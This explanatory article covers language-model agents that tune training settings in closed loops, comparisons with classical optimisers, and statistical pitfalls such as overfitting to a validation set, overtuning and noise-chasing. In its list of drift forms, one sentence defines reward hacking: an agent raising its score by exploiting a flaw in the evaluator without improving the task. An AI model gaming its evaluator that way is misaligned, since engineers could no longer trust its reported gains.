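# Automated parameter tuning by language-model agents: how the feedback loop drifts and how its choices are checked

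## How a language model tunes parameters in a loop

In automated parameter tuning, a program searches for settings that make a system work better. The settings may be numbers (such as the size of a database's cache), options (such as which training algorithm to use) or passages of code. Engineers have long used numerical algorithms for this search, and more recently they have also used language-model agents. An agent of this kind is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or starting a run, reads the result and chooses the next action. In a closed tuning loop, the result of one change, and the agent's comment on it, influence the next change.

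### The basic terms

The learning rate of a neural network is a convenient example. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce its errors, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. A low rate makes training slow, and a high one makes it unstable. No formula gives the best value in advance, so engineers try several.

Suppose an agent is tuning a small model that predicts text, and the learning rate is currently 0.004. That value and the values of all the other settings the agent may change make up one configuration. After each training run, an evaluator, here a short program, tests the model on the same text, called the validation set, and prints a score. The score here is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The incumbent is the best-scoring configuration accepted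 so far. If the rate of 0.004 scored 0.990 and a rate of 0.008 then scores 0.988, the new configuration can replace the incumbent, provided it meets the acceptance rule, a condition fixed before the search began.

The engineers care about true performance, meaning how well a configuration does the intended task on cases the loop has not used. They can only estimate this, by keeping back a holdout, which is data the loop never touches, and testing the final configuration on it after the search. They cannot use the validation set for this estimate, because the loop picked its incumbent for scoring well on that data.

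One cycle of the loop has six steps.

1. The agent reads the incumbent and the record of earlier trials, and proposes a change, such as raising the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008.
2. A script runs the system with the new configuration.
3. The evaluator measures the result and returns a score.
4. The agent writes a critique, its judgment of the result and its cause: for example, that the model had been learning too slowly.
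5. The loop applies the acceptance rule, and either keeps the change or reverts to the incumbent.
6. The agent or the script records the trial, and the next cycle starts from that record.

### Autoresearch

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It tunes the training code of a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). It has three main files. The first, prepare.py, downloads the data and contains the evaluation code, and the codebase guide *Autoresearch* lists it as read-only for the agent. The second, train.py, which the agent edits freely, contains the whole model, the optimiser and the training loop in about 630 lines, according to Garry's List. The third, program.md, contains the human's instructions in ordinary English.

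The notes *karpathy/autoresearch* summarise those instructions. The agent changes train.py to test an idea, runs it for five minutes and reads the score, which is measured in bits per byte on validation text. It commits the change to the version-control system Git if the score improves and resets the file if the score gets worse. After a crash, it tries a few fixes and then gives up. It should never stop to ask a human. The industry analyst Janakiram MSV named this pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and reduced it to one file the agent may modify, one metric and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Fortune, 2026).

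The time limit affects which changes the agent keeps. In one run of 83 experiments, the agent kept 15 changes. An early one halved the amount of text in each training step, so that more steps fitted into five minutes. The agent also raised one learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008, the change in the example above, and another from 0.6 to 0.8. The evidence for each kept change was one better score in one five-minute experiment, although Garry's List captioned the chart of this run with the remark that every kept change helped.

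Karpathy's longer campaign lasted about two days. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes on a model of depth 12 and kept about 20. The gains added up and carried over to a model of depth 24. There, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. This result is better evidence than the number of changes kept, because the larger model played no part in choosing them and so served as a rough holdout. But it was a single comparison with all the changes applied together, so it doesn't show which ones reduced the training time or whether a different search would have found them sooner.

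### The score and the critique

After each trial, the agent has a score and a critique. The evaluator computes the score, which anyone with the code and data can recompute, while the model that proposed the change writes the critique. Autoresearch uses the score to decide whether to keep the change, and the agent reads its earlier critiques before making the next proposal.

An unsupported explanation can be reinforced in this way. Suppose the agent writes, after the better run at 0.008, that the model being trained had been learning too slowly. That may be right, but the measurement shows only that one run scored better than another, which may be luck. In the next cycle, the language model's input includes the explanation alongside the scores, and the agent raises a second learning rate because of it. If the score improves, the agent can write that this confirms the diagnosis. If it doesn't,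 the agent can blame something else, perhaps too short a warm-up, and keep the diagnosis. Ten cycles later, the record may contain several comments that agree because each drew on the one before, but no run that tested the explanation.

Experiments show that agents tune better when they can see measurements from their earlier attempts. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks built from machine-learning research code and gives each agent a baseline run and five attempts to improve on it. A score of 0 equals the baseline, and 1 equals the result that the original researchers reported. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, averaged 0.148 when it saw the metrics and logs of its earlier attempts and 0.052 when it did not. It therefore achieved about a third of the gain using only general knowledge and the baseline run.

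Letting the agent interpret training diagnostics also has some value. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) compared an agent that could read these diagnostics with a simpler one that saw only past configurations and their scores. Both tuned a classifier on census data in which one class was about three times as common as the other. The simpler agent left the setting that corrects for this imbalance almost unchanged in all three runs, while the agent with diagnostics noticed the imbalance and raised the setting to between 3 and 4. The classifier's AUC (a quality measure where 1 is perfect) was 0.9314 with diagnostics and 0.9303 without. That difference is well below the 0.005 that Li considers distinguishable with three runs, so it is unclear how much this change improved the classifier.

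### Comparison with classical optimisers

Fortune also reported that some critics saw little new in Karpathy's loop. Several of the changes the loop kept, such as new batch sizes and learning rates, are the kind that numerical optimisers were finding long before language models. Random search draws each configuration from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the most promising configuration to try next; a common version is TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws candidates from a normal distribution over the settings, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored well. None of these methods uses knowledge of what a learning rate is, but all except random search keep an exact numerical summary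 of the search.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, first posted in March 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's task: four classical, four that relied on a language model, and one hybrid. The group extracted 14 settings from the training script. Each method had 24 hours of GPU training time, in five-minute trials, and ran three times from different random seeds. All started from Karpathy's default configuration, which scores about 0.991. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off and no tools. The group then repeated some of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both frontier models of early 2026.

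| Method in the study by Ferreira and colleagues | Best score, mean ± standard deviation (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid), Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid), Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
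| LLAMBO (paper version), Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When the search was limited to the 14 settings, the classical methods clearly won. The agent that could only choose values for those settings stayed near its starting point. Its average jump between consecutive trials was about a seventh of TPE's, and it ended close to the default score. Letting the agent edit the code improved its results, and using a stronger model improved them further. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent trailed TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of TPE's variation between runs, so the two were effectively tied. According to the project page, Ferreira and colleagues extended the experiments from three seeds to between five and eight in May 2026 and added a caveat about the original results. With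 the extra runs, the mean was 0.9753 for the agent and 0.9755 for TPE.

The group attributes the weaker results to language models' trouble tracking the state of a search. Some configurations crash the run because they need more memory than the GPU has. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid those configurations. LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model inside Bayesian optimisation, crashed in 48% of its trials in one version and 61% in another, about as often as random search. The 61% is weak evidence for the group's explanation, because that version hides failed trials from the part of the method that predicts results. The 48% is stronger evidence, because that version included the failures in the prompt. The code-editing agent also crashed less often with better models, from 19% with the smallest Qwen to 5% with Opus 4.6, which suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the model's size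 and generation.

In Centaur, the hybrid, CMA-ES runs the search. On 30% of trials, the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal and internal state (the centre, width and shape of the cloud), along with the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model may then override the proposal, and the 27B model always did. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those from the model's proposals. In one trial that produced a new best configuration, the model replaced the odd batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware, and switched the network to a form of attention that needs less memory. Ferreira and colleagues credit such domain knowledge for the hybrid's lead. In the run they examined closely, however, the language model's proposals accounted for 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so they were no more productive than those of CMA-ES. When the 27B model made 80%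 of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, which is worse than CMA-ES alone, though that figure comes from only two seeds.

Li's study, also from March 2026 and also with Claude Opus 4.6, asked how the loop should decide what to keep. Greedy acceptance keeps a candidate only if its score strictly improves on the incumbent's. Simulated annealing, an older method, sometimes keeps a worse candidate so that the search can escape a dead end. If *M* is a score where higher is better, θ the incumbent and θ′ a worse candidate, annealing accepts the candidate with probability

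*P* = exp[(*M*(θ′) − *M*(θ)) / *T*]

where *T*, the temperature, shrinks every round. On a task of writing diagnostic rules for breast cancer, Li set the first temperature so that one extra error among 114 validation cases would pass with a probability of about 0.85.

Annealing's extra exploration did not improve the results. On the cancer task, three greedy runs averaged 95.9% test accuracy after 3.3 rounds, compared with 94.1% after 6.7 rounds for annealing. The two tied on the census data, but greedy acceptance needed about 13 evaluations and annealing about 28. Li attributes this to the model proposing from a narrow range of conventional configurations, where there are few dead ends to escape. On all four of the study's tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round. The narrow range also means the model can miss good configurations. On the census data, CMA-ES found an unusual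 configuration that no agent proposed, and it scored as well as the best agent run. Preliminary experiments had accepted changes based on test scores, which made annealing look better because its extra rounds gave it more chances to select for the test data. Li therefore kept the test data out of every acceptance decision in the main experiments.

Li's agents matched classical methods that Ferreira and colleagues found superior. Evaluation budgets probably explain much of the difference. Li's agents made between about 3 and 33 evaluations, and the methods on Karpathy's task made about 290 or more. A short search favours a model that starts with good guesses, because a statistical optimiser needs trials to learn from. Li's agents could also read logs and run code.

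Newer comparisons fit this reading and favour agents more. In July 2026, Huai and colleagues measured scores of 0.407 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.305 for GPT-5.5 with five attempts per task, against 0.018 for the best classical method. Five attempts are very few for a statistical optimiser, and the agents also saw logs and task descriptions that the optimisers did not. The benchmark scores the last attempt, not the best, which penalises any method that is still exploring at the end. Sonnet's last attempt still failed to beat the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks.

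The broadest test, *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), compared an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with numerical optimisers on mathematical test functions, machine-learning settings, databases, chip layouts and molecules. The agent came first in every domain except databases, where TuRBO, a Bayesian method that searches in a small region around good points, scored 0.660 to the agent's 0.525. The score gives 70% of its weight to the average quality of the best result so far, which rewards a fast start. When the researchers hid the names and meanings of the settings, the agent's mean score on six real-world tasks dropped from 0.595 to 0.465, so a good part of its strength comes from knowing what the settings are. In another experiment, the agent began the search and TuRBO finished it, which scored 0.570, level with the agent alone (0.569) and well above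 TuRBO alone (0.475). A stronger model added little. On five tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584.

In autumn 2026, *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 66% of a specialised method's performance on 23 molecular design tasks, with 21% of the evaluations that method used. This comparison doesn't show which would perform better with equal budgets. *Automating ML for Science*, from the same autumn, reported that agents restricted to running standard optimisers over existing settings performed well below unrestricted agents on every benchmark. Most of the unrestricted agents' gain came from changing the model's structure or the training method, which a search over a fixed list of numbers cannot do.

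### Drift

These comparisons measure how fast a method improves a score. A loop can do that and still go wrong. Drift is the movement of its choices away from true performance, or from the stated task, while the loop reports progress. It takes several forms:

- A loop overfits to its score when it keeps the best of many trials on one validation set, and the extreme case is overtuning, where the search ends with an incumbent that truly performs worse than an earlier one.
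- It chases noise when it accepts gains smaller than the difference between two runs of the same configuration.
- It puts self-critique in place of measurement when the agent's explanation of a result steers the search although no run has tested it.
- It forgets when, over a long campaign, the agent repeats changes that have already failed.
- It falls into reward hacking when the agent raises the score by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluator measures it, and the task itself gets done no better.

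## Overfitting to a score by keeping the best of many trials

A tuning loop keeps whichever configuration scores best. Each score depends partly on luck because the evaluator tests each configuration on a limited number of cases. A lucky configuration is more likely to win, so the winning score tends to overstate true performance, even when the agent behaves honestly and the evaluator works as intended.

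### The best of 100 equal configurations

Suppose an agent tries 100 configurations of a classifier, all of them truly 80% accurate, and the evaluator scores each one on 1,000 cases. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the true value, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

About two thirds of the scores will therefore lie between 78.7% and 81.3%. The best score will usually lie well above that range. If the configurations make their errors independently, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true value, so the expected best score is

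80 + 2.51 × 1.26 ≈ 83.2%.

The loop would report a gain of about three points even though no configuration is better than any other. The expected best score is 81.9% with 10 configurations and 84.1% with 1,000, so the overstatement grows slowly with the number of trials. More validation cases reduce it. With 4,000 cases instead of 1,000, the expected best score among 100 configurations falls to about 81.6%.

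In this example, keeping the luckiest configuration doesn't reduce true accuracy, since all 100 are equally good. But luck can also hide a real improvement. If one configuration is truly 81% accurate and the other 99 are 80% accurate, the better one gets the top score in only about 5% of searches.

### Shared validation cases

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption. The evaluator scores every configuration on the same cases, and some cases are hard for all of them. If the validation set happens to contain many hard cases, all the scores go down together and the ranking stays the same. Only the luck that differs between configurations affects which one wins. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected best score in the example becomes

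80 + 2.51 × 1.26 × √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 gives 82.2%, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 81.0%. At 0.9, the configuration that is truly one point better wins about half the time instead of 5% of the time. The shared luck may still make all the scores a point too high or too low, so a comparison between two configurations is more reliable than either score alone.

Real models make similar errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would lower the best score in the example to about 82.0%. Mania and colleagues also found that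 the models produced by a large hyperparameter search were highly similar.

They then calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models chosen in advance, a standard bound gave 257,397, and accounting for similarity between the models raised the number about fourfold. With a validation set of 1,000 cases, even one model of this accuracy would have less than a 95% chance of scoring that close, because the standard error is more than a point.

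### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

An inflated score and a bad choice are different problems, and Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave them separate definitions. Let *v*(*t*) be the incumbent's error on the validation set after trial *t*, and *e*(*t*) its true error. Then:

- Meta-overfitting is *e*(*t*) − *v*(*t*), the amount by which the score flatters the incumbent.
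- Overtuning is *e*(*t*) minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. It is zero if the current incumbent is truly the best one the search has had.
- Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest true improvement so far, which is *e*(1) minus that same lowest true error. A value of 0.5 means that the search has lost half of its real gain, and a value above 1 means that the incumbent is now worse than the starting configuration.

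A search of five trials, with invented numbers, separates the three measures.

| Trial | Validation error of this trial | True error of this trial | Incumbent | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 17.0% | 18.0% | Trial 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 17.0% | Trial 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.0% | 19.0% | Trial 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
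| 5 | 15.5% | 20.5% | Trial 5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

After trial 2, the score is one point below the true error, but the loop has made the right choice, so there is meta-overfitting without overtuning. Trial 3 has the lowest true error of the five but never becomes the incumbent. Overtuning does not include such missed configurations. Schneider and colleagues measure them separately as test regret, which is 3.5 points at the end of this search. By trial 5, the loop's reported error has fallen steadily from 20.0% to 15.5%, while the true error has risen above its starting value.

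Schneider and colleagues consider overtuning the more important problem, because a search uses validation scores mainly to rank configurations. The inflated score also matters to an engineer deciding whether to deploy the result.

### How common overtuning is

To measure overtuning, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large tuning studies, which covered many learning algorithms, datasets and metrics. The searches drew configurations at random or from a fixed grid, and the records included results on separate test data. Relative overtuning becomes unstable when a search barely improves performance, so they excluded runs whose test performance improved by less than 0.001 on a metric such as accuracy. This removed about 38.5% of the runs.

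Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning and about 70% had lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% had severe overtuning, meaning the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started from. That is about 6% of all runs, but some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began. The rates varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

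These rates are probably somewhat too high. The calculation compares the final incumbent with the incumbent that scored best on the test data, which are also a limited sample. An earlier incumbent may have scored best partly by luck, so the calculation can show a little overtuning where none exists.

The group used one of the seven studies to find out what makes overtuning more likely. That study contained 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, with four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data. The algorithm had the largest effect. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for the elastic net, a simple linear model. The odds with 5,000 cases were about half those with 500. Longer searches raised the odds, but most of the increase came in the first 250 trials.

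### Proposals that depend on earlier scores

The calculation for 100 configurations assumed a list fixed in advance. In a closed tuning loop, the agent reads each score before it proposes the next configuration, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Each score contains a little information about the particular cases in the validation set, so later configurations can fit the peculiarities of those cases even though the agent never sees the cases.

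Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. Half of the cases were training data and half were a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, selected the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data, and combined them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves.

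Each correlation in this experiment was small and due to chance, and the vote added 500 of them together. A tuning agent does something similar when it tests many small changes on one validation set and builds each new configuration on the changes it has kept. In the worst case, *k* adaptive trials on *n* cases can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), whereas the error for trials chosen in advance grows only with √((log *k*)/*n*).

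Adaptive overfitting also occurs in ordinary tuning. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) ran random search and Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search and 100 repetitions. To separate adaptation from the luck of picking the best of many trials, they measured the gap between validation and test scores for every proposed configuration, including those the search did not keep. In random search, the average gap should stay near zero because no proposal depends on an earlier score. If the average gap rises during a Bayesian search, the search is adapting its proposals to the validation set.

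The gap between validation and test scores rose significantly on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of 19 with more classes, and 3 of 16 where the task was to predict a number. On a census dataset with 500 validation cases, the average proposal near the end of a Bayesian search had a validation score about 0.8 points too high. The configuration that the search selected scored 2.2 points too high, because picking the best validation score added to the overestimate. Across the two-class datasets, the selected configuration's accuracy averaged 3.3 points lower on the test data than on the validation data.

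Larger validation sets narrowed the gap between validation and test scores more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. On the census data, Bayesian optimisation's gap was 1.1 times as large as random search's when both used 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times as large when they used 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found configurations that did better on the test data, so learning from earlier scores is worthwhile even though it makes the final score less trustworthy.

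### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult a holdout many times without overfitting to it. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, such as the accuracy of a classifier, the program computes the answer on both datasets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which was 0.04 in the experiment, the program returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

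On the data with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy and gave a valid estimate instead. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout. In a tuning loop, the validation set could take the place of the training data, and Thresholdout would show the agent when validation and holdout scores began to diverge.

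The method permits a very large number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this condition as the method's main limit, since the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The formal guarantee also needs a lot of data. To ensure with 95% probability that 100 answers are all within five points of the truth, with a budget of one overfitting query, the theorem's formula requires about 5.5 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 in their experiment, with looser settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover their good results.

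### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, dealt with a narrower problem, the public leaderboard of a machine-learning contest. Contestants submit predictions, see their score on hidden data and try again, much as a tuning agent does. A leaderboard only has to be right about the best submission so far, and this makes a simpler rule possible. The rule uses a loss, such as an error rate, where lower is better:

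1. Before the contest, the organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and sets the best published loss to infinity.
2. For each submission, the program computes the loss on the hidden data.
3. If this loss is lower than the best published loss by more than η, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the program publishes the old best again and reveals nothing more about the submission.

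Suppose the best published loss is 0.20. A submission with a loss of 0.194 is not a full step better, so the contestant sees 0.20 again. One with a loss of 0.187 passes, and the program publishes 0.19. The next submission must then score below 0.18.

The rule works because it releases little information. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by a full step of η only about 1/η times, so the contestant learns from most submissions only that they did not lower the best loss by a full step. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, whereas the error of a leaderboard that publishes exact scores can grow with √*k*. If *k*, the number of submissions, rises from 100 to 10,000, the worst-case error of the exact leaderboard increases tenfold, while the bound for the Ladder increases by about a quarter.

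Another test of the Ladder rule used an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard with exact scores and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined answer soon appeared much better than chance, although it was no better than chance on other data. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias.

Choosing η in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt gave a version that sets the step from the data. It compares the new submission with the best one case by case, takes the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*. Two submissions with similar errors have a small *s*, so a smaller gain is enough. The threshold corresponds to a lenient significance level of roughly 0.15, and Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated use. When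 they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, the rankings barely changed. That contest already had little overfitting, so the result shows that the rule did no harm there.

Autoresearch, by contrast, effectively uses a step size of zero and shows the agent the exact score of every trial. Hiding the rejected scores would protect the validation set, but agents tune better when they can see their earlier results. One compromise is to show the agent every validation score and use a Ladder on separate data to decide which changes to keep.

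Agents that run in parallel and share their findings, but each have a separate Ladder, would be in the same position as one contestant with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the data a Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, so the agents should share a single Ladder.

### Little overfitting in Kaggle contests

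Many heavily used test sets have remained useful in practice, although the theory suggests they should soon become useless. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. If contestants overfit to the public part, they should score lower on the private part.

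In the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric, the two scores nearly always agreed closely. One of these contests received 35,247 submissions and still showed no sign of a gap. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting is most likely, the scores typically differed by less than one point. Of the three exceptions, one contest had not split its data properly, one had data from only seven people, and one had a public test set of 90 cases.

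A stricter statistical test found more differences between public and private scores than chance should produce, especially among the top submissions. But these test sets are large enough that even a tiny difference is detectable, and similar submissions tend to deviate together. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine-learning work.

New test data for ImageNet led to a similar conclusion. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, although *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) cautions that this rules out only the most dangerous form of adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) offers two partial explanations. One is that models resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of trials. The other is that researchers tend to publish a model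 only if it clearly beats the previous best, so the field behaves somewhat like the Ladder algorithm.

### Agents that run hundreds of trials

The Kaggle results carry over to a tuning agent only if its circumstances are similar, and the size of the validation set probably matters most. The four largest accuracy contests had between 3,171 and about 530,000 public test cases, whereas Li's agent for breast-cancer diagnosis chose between rules on 114 validation cases. With 114 cases and 96% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly two patients. An agent that runs hundreds of trials on so few cases would be closer to the exceptional contest with 90 cases than to the typical one.

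Kaggle contestants know that private data will decide the winner, and the platform limits how often they can submit. An agent told to improve the validation score has no such reason for restraint, and it can submit a new configuration every five minutes.

The conventional configurations that Li's agent favoured probably make similar errors, which should also reduce the problem. The bits-per-byte score in Karpathy's loop averages over the whole validation text, so if the text is long, sampling luck affects it much less than it affects accuracy on a few hundred cases. Repeated runs address a separate source of luck, the randomness of training.

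Recent measurements on numerical optimisers give some idea of how large the effect is likely to be. Schröder and colleagues ran searches about as long as an overnight agent run, using an optimiser that, like an agent, chose new configurations based on earlier scores. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) examined a task closer to those that agents perform, adapting four small language models to two classification tasks in 480 searches of 30 trials each. The final gap between validation and test accuracy averaged 0.2 points on a sentiment task with 8,980 validation cases and just under 0.9 points on a reading task with 1,257.

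Overtuning in these searches averaged 0.04 points on the sentiment task and 0.28 on the reading task. Both figures are smaller than the standard error of a single test score, so some of it may be noise in the test data. The gap was still growing at trial 30, and in the later trials it was larger for TPE, which learns from earlier scores, than for random search.

A language model may adapt to a validation set more or less than TPE does. It uses prior knowledge as well as scores, which should make its proposals less dependent on chance patterns in the data. But it can also read logs and edit code, which gives it more ways to fit a particular set of cases, even without a planted shortcut. An engineer can measure the effect by recording a test score for every trial, kept or not, and hiding these scores from the agent until the search ends. If the average gap between validation and test scores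 grows from early to late proposals, the agent is adapting to its validation set. If the engineer then uses the test scores to choose another configuration, the test data can no longer serve as a single-use holdout.

### Cross-validation, reshuffled splits and early stopping

Cross-validation makes each score depend less on one set of cases. In five-fold cross-validation, a script divides the data into five parts, trains the model five times, each time leaving out a different part to score it on, and averages the five scores. Repeating this with five different divisions takes 25 training runs. In the statistical model that Schneider and colleagues fitted to the 14,400 searches, five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about 25% compared with a single validation set, and the repeated version reduced them by about 38%.

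Cross-validation can add many hours to an agent's search. One hundred five-minute trials take a little over eight hours, but about 42 with five-fold cross-validation and about 208 with the repeated version. The search still reuses the same data throughout. On the census data, ten-fold cross-validation lowered the final gap for Bayesian optimisation from 2.2 to 1.3 points, but Schröder and colleagues still found significant adaptive overfitting on all four datasets where they tried it.

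Reshuffling takes fewer resources. The script draws a new random split into training and validation data for each trial, so the proposals can't adapt to one fixed split. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely on average across all their conditions. But when the search used a single validation set and AUC as its score, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to configurations that were actually better.

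In the same setting, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting. This fits the earlier formula, because when configurations are tested on different cases, the chance errors in their scores are less correlated and the best score is more inflated. An engineer who reshuffles may therefore get a better configuration with a more misleading score. Reshuffling also rules out the case-by-case comparison that the Ladder's automatic step size needs.

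Early stopping limits the number of trials, which makes the search less likely to keep a configuration that scored well by luck. Schneider and colleagues tested a stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation that weighs the expected further improvement against the uncertainty of the cross-validation score. Where overtuning occurred, the rule reduced its relative size by about a quarter. The searches already used cross-validation, which left less overtuning to prevent. Stopping early can also miss configurations that are truly better. The rule may stop at the wrong time because there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score.

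A language-model agent has no statistical model for calculating expected improvement, so it cannot use this rule directly. A simple alternative is a fixed limit on the number of trials. In the random searches, most of the added risk came in the first half, so cutting 500 trials to 400 would have done little to prevent overtuning. A much lower limit would have given the search less chance to find a good configuration.

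## Changes smaller than the noise

Two training runs of the same neural network configuration score differently even on the same validation cases, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing the seed changes the score. A larger validation set therefore does not remove all the random variation in scores. A loop that accepts gains smaller than the variation between seeds can keep changing its configuration without improving it, even if it never overfits.

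### Deming's funnel experiment

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and a marble to show how needless adjustments make a stable process worse. The experimenter drops the marble through the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper and may move the funnel after each drop. Deming called such needless adjustments "tampering", according to the Deming Institute.

Measure all positions along one line, with the target at 0. If the funnel is at *f*(*k*) for drop *k*, the marble comes to rest at *x*(*k*) = *f*(*k*) + ε(*k*), where the errors ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The funnel starts over the target. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists Deming's four rules for moving it:

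- Rule 1 leaves the funnel alone. Each result is *x*(*k*) = ε(*k*), with variance σ².
- Rule 2 moves the funnel from its current position by the full error, in the opposite direction. The new position is *f*(*k*) − *x*(*k*) = −ε(*k*), so the next result is ε(*k*+1) − ε(*k*), with variance 2σ².
- Rule 3 also moves the funnel in the opposite direction, but measures from the target, so the new position is −*x*(*k*). The marble swings from side to side, and the variance grows to *k*σ².
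- Rule 4 puts the funnel over the spot where the marble last landed. The result is the sum of all the errors so far, a random walk with variance *k*σ².

With σ = 1 cm, the typical distance from the target at the hundredth drop is 1 cm under rule 1, 1.4 cm under rule 2 and 10 cm under rules 3 and 4. Rule 2 does worse than rule 1, though it seems sensible, because the funnel was already in the right place and each correction adds the random error of the last drop to the next one.

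A funnel that is off target needs a correction. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping several marbles without moving the funnel, then correcting once by their average error. After *n* drops, the error in that correction has variance σ²/*n*, so later results have variance σ²(1 + 1/*n*) around the target. Correcting after ten drops gives 1.1σ², compared with 2σ² after one drop.

### When the process itself moves

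Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that situations where adjustment does harm are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where engineers have used active control with excellent results for decades. A process needs adjustment when the process itself is moving.

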